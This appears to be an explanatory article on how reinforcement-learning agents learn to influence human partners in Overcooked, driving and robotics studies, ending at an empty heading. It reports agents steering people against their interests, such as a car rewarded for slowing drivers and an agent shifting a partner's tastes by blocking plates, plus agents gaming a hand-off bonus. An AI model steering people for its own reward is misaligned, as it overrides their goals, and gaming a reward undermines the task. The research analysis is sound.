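# How AI Agents Learn to Influence Human Partners in Cooperative Games, and What Influence Should Be Permitted

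## What does it mean for an AI to influence its partner in a shared task?

In research on people and machines working together, influence means behaviour by an artificial agent that changes what a person does and thereby improves the agent's own results. A self-driving car influences another driver when it edges into the next lane and the driver there slows down to leave a gap. Engineers often want this effect, since a car that never influenced other drivers would struggle to merge. Influence can also develop without anyone planning it, because many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a higher score on a measure the designers chose. If a person's actions affect the score, the agent may be able to raise it by changing those actions.

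Much of the evidence comes from a single cooperative cooking game. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) used it at Berkeley for experiments in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, with an agent that had learned only from recordings of people playing.

### A kitchen with two cooks

The game is a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built it for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* because they found no existing test environment that made coordination hard enough. Two players each control a cook on a small grid of tiles with onion dispensers, dish dispensers, pots, counters and a serving area. At each timestep, a player picks one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stand still, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the cook (take an onion,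 drop it in a pot, set a dish on a counter). Three onions go into a pot and cook for 20 timesteps. A player then has to fetch a dish, put the soup in it and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, and they aim to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out. The Berkeley version adds tomatoes as a second ingredient.

*Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) points out that coordination can fail at two levels. Two cooks who both fetch a dish for the same soup waste a trip, and two cooks who pick the same path collide. Which problem dominates depends on the floor plan. Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts, and *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses all five. Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit mostly test how cooks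 share narrow space or pass onions across a counter. The other two matter more for influence. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook stands closer to the onions and the other closer to the serving area, so each is better placed for a different job. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone, because one side has the ingredients and dishes and the other has the pots and the serving area.

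Hong and colleagues chose the game because it is popular, its rules are easy to interpret, and people play it badly when they misread their partner. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that it is a poor test of whether an agent can cooperate with a partner it has never met. They trained ten agents separately and then mixed the pairs. In Asymmetric Advantages, mixing did not change the score (278 points either way). In Forced Coordination, it lowered the score by 61 points, but the loss shrank to 8 once training had covered a wider range of starting situations, so most of the loss came from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible plans. This objection matters less for the study of influence, where the question is whether the agent changes what a person does. They also observe that both players can see the whole kitchen, which is relevant to influence because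 it leaves an agent no hidden facts about the kitchen to exploit, only a partner's habits or ignorance of how the scoring works.

### States, actions and rewards

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard vocabulary. The state is a description of the situation at one moment: where both cooks stand, what they carry, how full each pot is. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward follows, which is a number that the designers attached to certain events in advance. A policy is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. What the algorithm tries to maximise is the expected total reward from the starting state s₀:

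V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, T is the last timestep, and E is the average over all chance outcomes, including the partner's moves. Designers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1 for each timestep, which favours speed. In Murphy's example, the factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

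Because the sum of rewards covers the whole episode, an action that earns no reward itself can still be the best one available. Picking up an onion scores zero, for example, but it may lead to a soup, which does score. The algorithm can learn that onions are useful from the reward for soup alone. The same holds for anything else that leads to more soup.

### The partner as part of the environment

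With a second cook in the kitchen, the next state depends on two actions, and the agent controls one of them. Murphy gives a formula for the environment as a single player meets it. In words:

chance of a next state, given the agent's action = the sum, over everything the partner might do, of (chance that the partner does it) × (chance of that next state, given both actions)

This formula includes the partner's policy as a set of probabilities, alongside the rules for pots and counters. A pot with three onions turns into soup after 20 timesteps, and a partner with a plate within reach picks it up, say, seven times out of ten. An agent maximising reward can treat both regularities the same way. Murphy notes that it can simply treat other players "as part of the environment" and use single-player methods. Carroll and colleagues did this by training a model on recordings of pairs of people to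 predict a human's next action from the state. They used the model as the second cook, then trained an agent as though it were the only player.

The incentive to influence follows almost at once. What people do depends on the state, and the agent's actions change the state, so the agent's actions change what people do, and some of those changes are worth points. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, write this down as an optimisation problem. Let g be a model that predicts the person's actions in response to the robot's actions a. The robot then looks for

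the a that maximises R(s₀, a, g(s₀, a))

where R is now the robot's total reward over the interaction. The robot's actions enter this expression directly and also through g, by way of the person's response. A procedure that maximises the whole expression will use the person's response wherever that pays, and no line of the program has to mention steering anybody.

*Agent Incentives* (2021), a theoretical paper, offers a test for such cases. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if being able to control that variable independently of everything else would make a difference to the agent's reward. The paper's example is a content recommender that earns reward for clicks. Users' opinions affect what they click on, so the recommender has an incentive to shift those opinions, although its designers only asked for clicks. To act on such an incentive, the agent also needs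 an action that does influence the person, and enough experience or data for training to find that action.

Unlike a pot, a human partner learns. A partner who took the plate seven times out of ten in the first few games may have worked out what the agent is doing by the twentieth. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) both call the resulting problem non-stationarity. When another player changes policy, the environment changes from the agent's point of view, and the agent's expected reward can rise or fall even if its own policy stays the same. The survey distinguishes this from random noise because the change results from the other player's learning.

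### Shared and conflicting rewards

Game theorists sort games by how the players' rewards relate. In a common-payoff game, everyone receives the same reward. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A general-sum game allows any mixture of the two. Standard Overcooked is a common-payoff game because both players receive the same reward for each dish. Carroll and colleagues give each player 20 points per dish and *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) gives each player 1, but the game is common-payoff in both cases.

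A small example from Carroll and colleagues suggests that an agent can have reason to influence its partner even when they fully share a reward. In a competitive game, the agent plans for the human reply that would be worst for it and expects 3 points. The human makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7 instead. In a cooperative game, the agent picks the branch that leads to 8 points if the human plays well, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1. Because a partner's mistakes lower the agent's own score, the agent benefits from preventing them and can learn to try.

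An agent and its partner may also nominally share a reward but pursue different ones during play. Hong and colleagues doubled the score for certain soups, so a partner who kept playing for the standard score was playing badly by the agent's measure. In other settings, the rewards openly conflict, but only in part. In a driving simulation by Sagheb and colleagues, the autonomous car earned reward for slowing the human driver down, while the participants earned points for making progress along the road. Both lost points in a collision, so their goals conflicted over the driver's speed but not over avoiding crashes.

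An agent can gain from influencing a person even when its reward is defined as that person's satisfaction. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows this with an example set in an Overcooked kitchen, assuming that people come to enjoy whichever task they do. Because three onions are delivered for every plate, a robot that maximises the person's enjoyment at each moment, judged by their tastes at that moment, has a reason to shift those tastes towards onions, which it can do by blocking the plates. If the designers instead tie the reward to the person's initial tastes, and the person started out caring only about plates, the robot has a reason to keep them from ever delivering an onion. The paper assumes this change of taste rather than finding it in players, but the example shows that sharing a person's reward doesn't remove the incentive to influence them.

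### Adapting to a partner and changing one

Influence differs from adaptation, in which the agent changes its own behaviour to suit the partner. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the human stands near the dish dispenser and a finished soup, and the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. The team would do best if the human added the onion and the agent served the soup, but the human is visibly about to fetch a plate. An agent that expects the human to play perfectly also heads for a plate, and the pot stays unfilled. An agent that adapts takes the human's plan as given and fills the pot itself, which is the second-best division of labour. An agent that influences tries to get the best division by making the human turn round, for instance by standing in front of the dishes.

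When Carroll and colleagues paired agents with 60 people, the agent trained with the human model outscored those trained with other AI players in three of the five layouts and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. They attributed the gains to adaptation. This agent used whichever pot the human was filling, while other agents waited at one pot for a soup that never came. People adapted too. In Coordination Ring, the agents trained only with AI players kept bumping into their human partners until the humans gave way. This changed the humans' behaviour, but the agents still scored below the one trained with the human model. Hong and colleagues distinguish their work from this study by choosing tasks in which the agent must change its partner's behaviour to succeed.

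### A formal definition, and a plate

Sagheb and colleagues define influence relative to the robot's original policy and the person's usual one. A new robot policy is influential if it has a higher expected cumulative reward than the original and the person follows a different policy from their usual one when interacting with it. The agents that bumped into people until the people gave way fail this test when the flexible agent is the baseline, because they changed how people acted but earned less reward than the flexible agent.

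The definition doesn't require a causal link between its two conditions, so a robot that became faster at its own job and also happened to startle people would qualify. In their informal account, Sagheb and colleagues do require that the change in the person's behaviour be what helps the robot, which is the sensible reading. The word "policy" also makes the definition too narrow. A cook who always grabs the nearest useful object follows the same policy whether or not a plate is within reach, even though the resulting action differs. On a strict reading, leaving a plate for that cook would not count as influence. Elsewhere the paper refers to shifts in "behavior", which fits this example better.

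In an invented example, a soup scores 40 points if the partner delivers it and 20 if the agent does. (The doubling resembles one of the Berkeley scoring rules.) The agent can make a detour to leave a plate on the counter beside the partner. The detour loses 5 points through delay but raises the chance that the partner delivers the soup from 0.2 to 0.7.

- Placing the plate: 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 29
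- Not placing it: 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 20 = 24

An agent that maximises expected reward places the plate. Under the looser reading of the definition, this counts as influence relative to a baseline of never placing a plate, because the agent's expected reward is higher and the partner delivers far more often.

A delivery by the partner is worth 20 points more than a delivery by the agent, so raising the partner's chance of delivering by d adds 20 × d points. The detour to place the plate loses 5 points, so it is worthwhile only when d is greater than 0.25. If the plate raised the chance only from 0.2 to 0.4, placing it would yield 23 points, one less than leaving it alone. If all deliveries scored 20, the detour would lose points however much it raised that chance. Whether placing the plate helps therefore depends on the scoring rule and on how readily this particular partner responds to plates.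 An agent that overestimates the response will waste time on detours.

Suppose the partner hates carrying soup, or was on her way to do something that mattered more to her. None of the numbers change, and the agent still places the plate. The formal definition has the same gap. Sagheb and colleagues give the person her own reward function, but it appears in neither of the two conditions, so a policy can be influential whether she gains or loses by it. Whether placing the plate is kind or manipulative depends on things the calculation leaves out, such as what the partner wanted and what she knew. In the driving simulation, the car's rewards conflicted with the people's. They earned points for making progress, so the better the car did at slowing them down, the fewer points they earned.

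## How does an agent learn to influence a partner who reacts to it?

To influence a person, an agent needs to predict how she will respond to its actions. Sagheb and colleagues wrote this prediction as a function g, and their formula works however g is obtained. Engineers can write g themselves by assuming that the person has certain goals and pursues them sensibly, or the agent can learn it by interacting with partners repeatedly. Some researchers instead add a bonus to the agent's reward whenever its actions change what somebody else does.

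### Planning against a model of the driver

A self-driving car that treats other cars as moving obstacles has to drive cautiously. When it needs to change lanes and the gap is short, it falls back and merges behind the other car. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) gave the car a model of how the other driver would respond. The car then merged in front of her because it predicted that she would brake.

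Let x₀ be the current state of the road, u_R the robot car's plan and u_H the human driver's plan. Each has a reward function, R_R and R_H. The calculation then has two lines:

u_H*(x₀, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(x₀, u_R))

The top line gives the driver's best reply to any plan the robot might adopt. The bottom line is Sagheb and colleagues' formula with that reply in place of g. It scores each robot plan together with the driver's reply and picks the plan with the highest score. This is a nested optimisation because one maximisation contains the other. Game theorists call this a leader-follower (or Stackelberg) game, in which the leader commits to a move after considering how the follower will reply.

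Nobody can observe a driver's reward function, R_H, directly. Sadigh and colleagues assume that drivers are "noisily optimal", meaning that they usually drive in ways that suit their goals, with the probability of a plan proportional to exp(R_H). On that assumption, one can estimate R_H from how people drive.

Some of the resulting behaviour looks like communication. The car blocked two lanes to get drivers to move into a third, and it backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. Nobody had programmed backing up as a signal. Sadigh and colleagues also ran a study with people, which suggested that the car could bring about the changes it planned.

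How much the robot influences the human depends on what the designers put into its reward, R_R. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) notes that the method works well when this reward explicitly encodes the human behaviour the designers want. In the 2016 work, the reward included the negative squared speed of the human's car, so the robot gained by slowing her down. If the reward depends only on the robot's own position and on avoiding crashes, her response barely affects it, and the robot plans much as a selfish driver would. The 2018 paper also points out that the method simplifies the interaction by having the robot plan first and by assuming that the human knows its whole plan and treats it as fixed. A real driver sees only what the car has done so far, and she may try to influence it in return.

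Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that driving is best modeled as a dynamic game, in which both sides keep affecting each other, but that such games take too much computation to solve in real time. Their planner solves a simpler strategic game and uses its value to guide detailed short-term planning. The planner also allows for drivers who don't always choose their best reply.

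An invented example shows why this allowance matters. Merging in front earns the car 10 points if the driver brakes and loses 100 if she doesn't. Merging behind earns 3 either way. If braking is better for her by any margin, the best-reply model predicts that she will certainly brake, so the car merges in front. A noisily optimal driver brakes with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), about 0.95, if braking is better for her by 3 units of reward, and merging in front is then worth 4.8 points on average. If braking is better by only 2 units, the probability falls to 0.88 and merging in front loses 3.1 points on average. A modest underestimate of how much she minds braking can therefore lead the car to make a dangerous merge.

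The nested calculation also grows quickly with the number of drivers, so *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) has each autonomous car compute its influence on a single human driver and treat everyone else's actions as fixed.

### Learning how a partner changes

A driver who has braked for the same car several times may stop braking for it. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an autonomous car that slows down for no apparent reason. The driver behind it also slows down the first time, but she drives round it the next time they meet. A planner with a fixed model of her goals would not account for this change.

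In multi-agent learning, opponent shaping means influencing how another player learns. The best-known method is Foerster and colleagues' LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness). It suits two programs that both learn by gradient ascent, adjusting their numerical parameters in whatever direction raises their own reward. If the programs have parameters θ₁ and θ₂ and expected rewards V₁ and V₂, an ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), while a LOLA learner adjusts it to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇V₂), its expected reward after the opponent takes one more learning step of size η. In its basic form, this requires the opponent's parameters, reward and learning rule. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) lists LOLA among the methods that assume access to a partner's strategy and to how it changes. A person has no parameters for an agent to read, and nobody has an equation for how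 she revises her plans. She may also change her mind completely after one bad experience, whereas LOLA is designed for opponents who learn in many small steps. An agent that interacts with people therefore has to estimate from their behaviour how they change.

Xie and colleagues do this with a method called LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent). It divides experience into separate interactions, such as one drive or one shot in a game of air hockey. During interaction i, the partner follows a latent strategy zⁱ, for example "follow the autonomous car" or "overtake it". The strategy stays the same until the interaction ends and then changes in a way that depends on what happened:

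zⁱ⁺¹ ~ f( · | zⁱ, τⁱ)

Here τⁱ is the agent's record of the interaction (its states, actions and rewards), and f is the unknown rule by which the partner changes strategy.

The agent never sees z, so two neural networks learn to stand in for it. The encoder reads the record of the last interaction and produces eight numbers, which serve as a guess at the partner's next strategy. The decoder takes those numbers together with a state and an action from the next interaction and predicts the state and reward that follow. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

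the sum, over all interactions i and timesteps t, of log p(s_t+1, r_t | s_t, a_t, τⁱ⁻¹)

This is the log-probability that the networks assign to what the agent experienced, given the previous interaction. Nobody has to label the partner's strategies. The decoder can predict well only if the eight numbers contain whatever about the partner affects the agent's results, so the encoder learns to put that information in them.

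A policy then chooses actions from the current state and the eight numbers. Reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximise

the sum over interactions i of γⁱ × E[ total reward in interaction i ]

where γ is the discount factor, applied here to whole interactions. The influence comes from summing over interactions. If only the current one counted, the partner's strategy would be a given and the agent could do no better than respond to it. Once later interactions count too, the agent's behaviour today affects the partner's strategy tomorrow, and tomorrow's strategy affects the agent's reward. Giving up 3 points now to move a partner from a strategy worth 5 points a round to one worth 7 pays for itself within two rounds, leaving discounting aside. The reward contains no bonus for influence.

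To isolate this effect, Xie and colleagues also trained a version without influence, which had the same encoder and decoder but maximised reward only in the current interaction. In one simulation, the agent chased a hidden target that moved round a circle between interactions, clockwise if the agent had finished inside the circle and anticlockwise if outside. The version without influence reached the target accurately every time. Full LILI learned to stop short or overshoot so that the target swung back and forth near the agent's starting point, which shortened the chase. In the other simulations, all the partner's strategies were equally good for the agent, and the two versions performed the same.

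The main test used two robot arms playing air hockey. The agent blocked, and the other robot shot left, middle or right, always away from where the agent had last blocked. A block earned 1 point, or 2 on the left. The agent blocked 18% of shots when it moved at random. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no model of the opponent blocked 44% over the last 100 interactions, while LILI blocked 91%. LILI also drew the opponent to the left, which received 41% of the shots in the last 200 interactions, compared with a third without influence. Left could receive at most half of the shots, because the opponent never shot the same way twice in a row. LILI's average reward was 1.15 per interaction, against 1.0 without influence.

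The opponent was a program with a simple rule and a short memory. In a harder version of the chasing game, the target's movement depended on the last eleven interactions, and LILI did only slightly better than the standard algorithm. Xie and colleagues think people rely on short histories, so they expect this limitation to matter little with human partners, but they didn't test that.

The researchers tested one expert human, who had ten minutes to practise and then took 40 shots. The agent blocked 29, compared with 18 for the standard algorithm. However, this was the version of LILI without influence, so the result shows that it could anticipate a person, but not that it could steer one. Full LILI was too brittle to use with people because it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which failed when humans shot imperfectly. Pandemic restrictions also prevented a larger planned study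 with ten or more participants.

### New partners with new habits

LILI assumes that the partner always changes strategy by the same rule, but people differ in how they react, and one person may react differently from one day to the next. Parekh and colleagues extended the method to handle these differences in RILI (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent). Its encoder uses the last four interactions rather than only the last one, so it can infer which rule the current partner is following. In their simulations, three partners with different rules took turns at random, and the agent was not told when the partner changed.

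When the trained agent meets a new partner, it keeps its policy and retrains only the encoder and decoder. It selects 10 to 80 varied stretches of behaviour from its earlier practice, predicts the reward each would earn with this partner, and carries out the one with the highest prediction. This is faster than starting again because skills such as pushing a block across a table work the same way with any partner.

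Parekh and colleagues tested RILI on 18 people. A robot arm pushed four coloured blocks towards a participant, who stacked them into a tower. The robot earned its maximum reward only for one order of colours, which the participants didn't know. Each person built 35 towers, either with RILI or with SILI, an earlier method that steers a partner towards one constant strategy. In the last five towers, RILI earned significantly more reward (p < 0.001). It had learned to place the blocks at different distances, so that people took the nearest first and built the right tower. SILI often left all four blocks at about the same distance, and people stacked them at random.

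Unlike the hockey test, this study did show a robot influencing people, since the robot's placement of the blocks changed what they built and raised its reward. But the experimenters had told participants how to respond to the blocks, because they worried that everybody would otherwise build from the bottom up. They instructed six people to build from the top down, six from the middle out and six from the ends in. The robot had to discover the rule each participant had just been given, and it had practised on simulated partners who followed two of the three rules. Participants also had no reason to prefer one tower to another. People with settled habits and their own idea of a good tower could be much harder to influence, and 35 towers may be too few to show whether people would notice what the robot was doing.

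### Paying an agent for influence

LILI and RILI learn to influence a partner only when doing so increases the task reward. Such influence can be hard to discover when rewards are rare. For example, if making a soup takes a long chain of actions by several cooks, an agent may never find out that leaving an onion in the right place would have helped.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by rewarding influence directly. An agent k receives

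r = α × e + β × c

where e is the ordinary reward from the game, c is a reward for influence, and α and β set their weights. To compute c, the algorithm compares two predictions of another agent's next action. One takes account of what k has just done. The other averages over everything k might have done instead, weighted by how likely k was to do it. The reward is the difference between the predictions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

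c = the sum over other agents j of D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ]

Suppose agent j would go left half the time on average, but goes left nine times out of ten after k's actual move. Then c = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If k's move makes no difference to j, c is zero.

Agents played two games in which they collect apples and each is tempted to take more than its share. In both games, agents trained with the influence reward collected more apples in total. One agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so agents that couldn't see as far could tell from its movements whether an apple had appeared. In this case influence helped all the agents, because its movements gave them accurate information.

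The reward c doesn't require influence to be cooperative. An agent could also earn it by standing in a doorway, since a partner who can't get through has to do something else. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others in non-cooperative ways, but they argue that influence through messages avoids the problem, because a listener trained only on its own reward will ignore messages that don't help it. This argument depends on the listener having had enough experience to learn which messages to ignore. The players in these experiments were all programs that had trained for a long time, and a person in her first game doesn't have that experience.

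Jiang, Croft and Burke (2024), in *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*, did test a related reward with people, but theirs works in the opposite direction. It pays the robot when the person's past moves shape the robot's next move. The measure is transfer entropy:

TE = H(robot's next action, ignoring the person) − H(robot's next action, given the person's past moves)

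H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The reward is high when the robot's behaviour is hard to predict on its own but easy to predict from what the person did. The researchers expected such a robot to be easier to understand, which should help the person reach her goal.

In the game, two players walk towards each other along a corridor. Each has a private goal, either to meet the other or to pass, so their goals can match or conflict. In simulation, two agents with the bonus succeeded in 92% of the rounds with matching goals, compared with 64% for two ordinary agents. The effect on people was much weaker. Twenty-six people each played 100 rounds on a screen against an agent with the bonus, an ordinary agent, and an agent that lost points for being responsive. When goals matched, people did better with the agent that had the bonus than with the one that lost points (p = 0.022). No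 other difference was significant, including the one between the agent with the bonus and the ordinary agent. In a second experiment, 21 people played in a real corridor with a robot, and the difference between bonus and penalty was not significant (p = 0.057 when goals matched).

The human results suggest that a responsive agent is a better partner than an unresponsive one, but they don't show a robot steering people for its own gain. Responsiveness was, if anything, a disadvantage when goals conflicted. In simulation, the agent with the bonus won only 37% of those rounds against an ordinary agent. On a simulated highway, a car with the same bonus drove faster, followed others more closely and crashed more often. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the car may have been closing in on others from behind to make them change lanes.

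### Steering a team towards what has worked

*Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) combines a reward for influence with a check on whether the influence leads to a useful result. Its method, Influence-Based Team Steering, trains agents for Overcooked kitchens with two or three cooks.

It begins by training five teams of artificial cooks. At each moment, the algorithm picks out the action that it expects to change the kitchen most, judging by where the cooks and objects are and who is holding what. It then checks whether a teammate takes that action within the next four timesteps. One predictor, ω, estimates the chance of this from the state of the kitchen alone. Another, q, also takes account of what cook i has just done. Cook i's influence reward is

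r_inf = the average over teammates j of max( q(j follows up | kitchen, i's action) − ω(j follows up | kitchen), 0 )

If agent i's action raises the chance of a follow-up from 0.30 to 0.35, i gets a reward of 0.05. It gets nothing for lowering the chance, whereas the reward Jaques and colleagues used counts a change in any direction. The cooks also receive the game's own reward and a small bonus that keeps the five teams from all playing alike.

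In Pipeline, a three-cook kitchen where items pass along a chain of cooks, the four-step window gave scores 32% higher than a one-step window, because teammates often need time to walk somewhere before they can respond. Extending the window to seven steps lost that gain. With a long window, the predictor gives credit for follow-ups that would have happened anyway.

The steering comes next. A neural network learns to look at the last 20 timesteps of play and estimate how closely they resemble each of the five teams. Call the resemblance to team m p(m), and let S(m) be a score from 0 to 1 for how well that team performed. The quality of the current play is then

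Q = the sum over teams m of p(m) × S(m)

and the agent that will eventually meet people trains on

r = game reward + 0.5 × max( Q ten timesteps later − Q now, 0 )

Suppose two teams have scores of 0.9 and 0.3. If play resembles theirs with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, Q is 0.42. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 ten timesteps later, Q has risen to 0.66 and the agent earns a bonus of 0.12. The agent can earn this bonus by changing its own behaviour or its teammates', because the network takes everyone's play as input.

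A simpler idea is to reward cooks for handing items to each other. Sheng and Paleja tried this in two kitchens with three cooks each, with twelve training runs for each method. The table gives the average scores and standard deviations.

| Reward used in training | Pipeline | Asymmetric Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 105 ± 17 | 177 ± 27 |
| Game reward plus influence reward | 156 ± 48 | 196 ± 24 |
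| Game reward plus hand-off bonus | 48 ± 48 | 108 ± 81 |

The hand-off bonus led to worse results than no bonus. In some runs, the cooks passed items back and forth to collect it and made no progress on the soup. In others, they largely ignored it. The steering reward may also be exploitable, though less severely, because it rewards every rise in Q and doesn't penalize a fall. An agent could in principle let play deteriorate and then be rewarded for the recovery. Sheng and Paleja don't report this happening, and they kept the steering reward small so that the game reward would dominate.

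They then ran a study with 30 people. Twenty played in pairs, two humans with one agent, and the other ten played alone with the agent. Everybody played three kitchens with each of three agents, without talking. The agents were the steering agent, one trained with a deliberately varied population of partners (MEP), and one whose varied partners came from a generative model (GAMMA). With two humans, the steering agent scored significantly higher in Forced Coordination, with 479 points against 435 for MEP and 423 for GAMMA (p = 0.035 for both). With one human, it scored significantly higher in Pipeline, with 251 points against 217 for MEP and 174 for GAMMA. The researchers had planned twelve comparisons, and they report no significant gains in the other eight.

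The gains came in kitchens where cooks can't make soup without each other, which fits the idea behind the method. But the study measured team scores, not whether people changed what they were doing, so the steering agent may have scored higher because it influenced its partners or because it adapted to them better. In the groups of three, participants still trusted the agents less than they trusted the other human.

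### Agents that only adapt

Many recent agents don't try to change their partner. TALENTS, which Li, Shi and colleagues presented in November 2025, learns a set of latent strategies much as LILI does, but uses them to recognise what kind of partner it has and adapt. If a partner heads for the dishes while a pot still needs an onion, an agent like TALENTS would add the onion itself. A leader-follower planner would block the way to the dishes if it predicted that this would produce more soup. LILI might accept a bad game if that made the partner start with onions in the next one. An agent with an influence reward would earn some of it just for changing what the partner did.

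It isn't clear how much steering adds to good adaptation. Sheng and Paleja note that TALENTS outperforms both MEP and GAMMA, but they left it out of their comparison because they considered its high-level, task-specific actions an unfair advantage. In the hockey test, the version of LILI that adapted without steering blocked 11 more of the human's 40 shots than the standard algorithm.

An agent designed to be adaptive may still influence people. The agents that made people give way in Coordination Ring were not trained to influence people either. Even an agent that optimizes only for the current game can gain by changing its partner's behavior early in that game, if its training partners responded to what it did.

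## Can an agent learn to steer people just by watching them play?

LILI, RILI and the agents with influence rewards all learned by trial and error, mostly with programs as partners. At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, Hong and colleagues presented an agent that learned from recordings of people playing Overcooked with each other, without a practice partner of its own. The researchers then paired it with people who didn't know how it was scored.

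### Why use recordings

An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so if it learns by playing with people, they have to play many bad games before it improves. Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game* notes that this can waste many human hours and is risky if the task involves knives. Hong and colleagues consider such experiments unsafe or unrealistic in many fields.

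The usual way around this is to practise with simulated people. For their cars, Sadigh and colleagues assumed a driver who mostly does what suits her goals. That assumption fails for partners who play badly because they are biased or lack information, and Hong and colleagues wanted to study those partners. Researchers can also script the partner, as Xie and colleagues did for air hockey, but people have too many biases for anyone to write rules for all of them.

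Carroll and colleagues had trained a model of the human partner on recorded games, which worked fairly well in this same kitchen. But an agent that practises with such a model also needs a simulator of the task, and many real tasks have none. Overcooked has one, but Hong and colleagues didn't use it because they wanted to find out what recordings alone could achieve. Rohan Paleja, a computer scientist at MIT Lincoln Laboratory who was not involved, told Science News that because the approach avoids a human model, it can be applied to many real problems that lack accurate simulated humans.

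### Learning from games that are already over

In offline reinforcement learning, each timestep of a recording becomes a dataset entry containing the state s, a player's action a, the reward r and the next state s′. For example, a cook is holding a plate (s), she puts it on the counter (a), nobody scores (r), and the plate is now on the counter (s′). The next state also reflects the other player's move, so the dataset contains information about how people react.

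From these entries, the algorithm estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as it can afterwards. Training pulls each estimate towards

Q(s, a) = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

where γ is the discount factor, 0.99 per timestep in the Berkeley study. In play, the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value.

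The maximum in this formula covers all six actions, including those that no player took in that situation. The neural network can only guess the value of those actions, and some of its guesses will be too high. The maximum tends to select these overestimates, and the formula then passes the error back to earlier states. An agent that could practise would try the overrated action, score badly and correct its estimate, but an agent that learns only from recordings can't do this.

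Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by adding a penalty to the training error. In the version that Hong and colleagues used, the penalty is

α × [ average over recorded states of log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average over recorded moves of Q(s, a) ]

Log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) is a smoothed maximum, close to the highest Q-value in the state. Reducing the penalty therefore lowers whichever Q-value stands out, while the subtracted term raises the Q-value of the action the player took. The coefficient α sets the penalty's weight. Suppose there are two actions, α is 1, and the recorded action has a Q-value of 10. If the network's estimate for the other action is 14, the penalty is 4.02, and training lowers the estimate. If the estimate is 6, the penalty is 0.02, and training barely changes it. The agent thus rarely picks an action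 merely because the network overestimates the value of something nobody tried.

Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, the estimated value of the agent's policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value, though individual Q-values can still be too high. The proof applies only to the environment that produced the recordings, which in a cooperative game includes the recorded partners. If the next partner ignores plates that the recorded ones would have picked up, the estimated value of the policy can be too high.

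### Stitching two games together

Conservative Q-learning keeps the agent close to what people did, but Hong and colleagues expected it to discover strategies that nobody had used by "stitching" together parts of different games. In their example, a player in one game picks up a plate by mistake, realises that she wants onions and drops the plate on the counter. In another game, a player notices a plate within reach, abandons what she was about to do and serves the soup. The agent could combine the two and learn to leave a plate for its partner, even if no single recording shows a player doing so.

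The formula for Q-values connects the two. Suppose a partner with a plate beside her delivers a 40-point soup ten timesteps later. The state with the plate beside her is then worth 40 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 36.2 points. Dropping the plate earned nothing in the game where it happened, but if it leads to a state like that one, the drop has a Q-value of 0 + 0.99 × 36.2, or about 35.8. An agent trained to imitate would learn only to drop plates about as often and as aimlessly as the players did.

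The penalty doesn't prevent this, because it applies to actions that are unusual for a state, not to unusual sequences of actions. People had put plates down and picked them up, so each step has support in the data. If no player had ever put a plate down, stitching could not have produced this behavior. Stitching also requires the network to treat the counter beside the partner as similar to counters where players had dropped plates. This was probably easier because the network received 64 hand-crafted features, such as the agent's position relative to the other player and to the nearest plate, instead of a full map of the kitchen.

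### Bonuses the partners didn't know about

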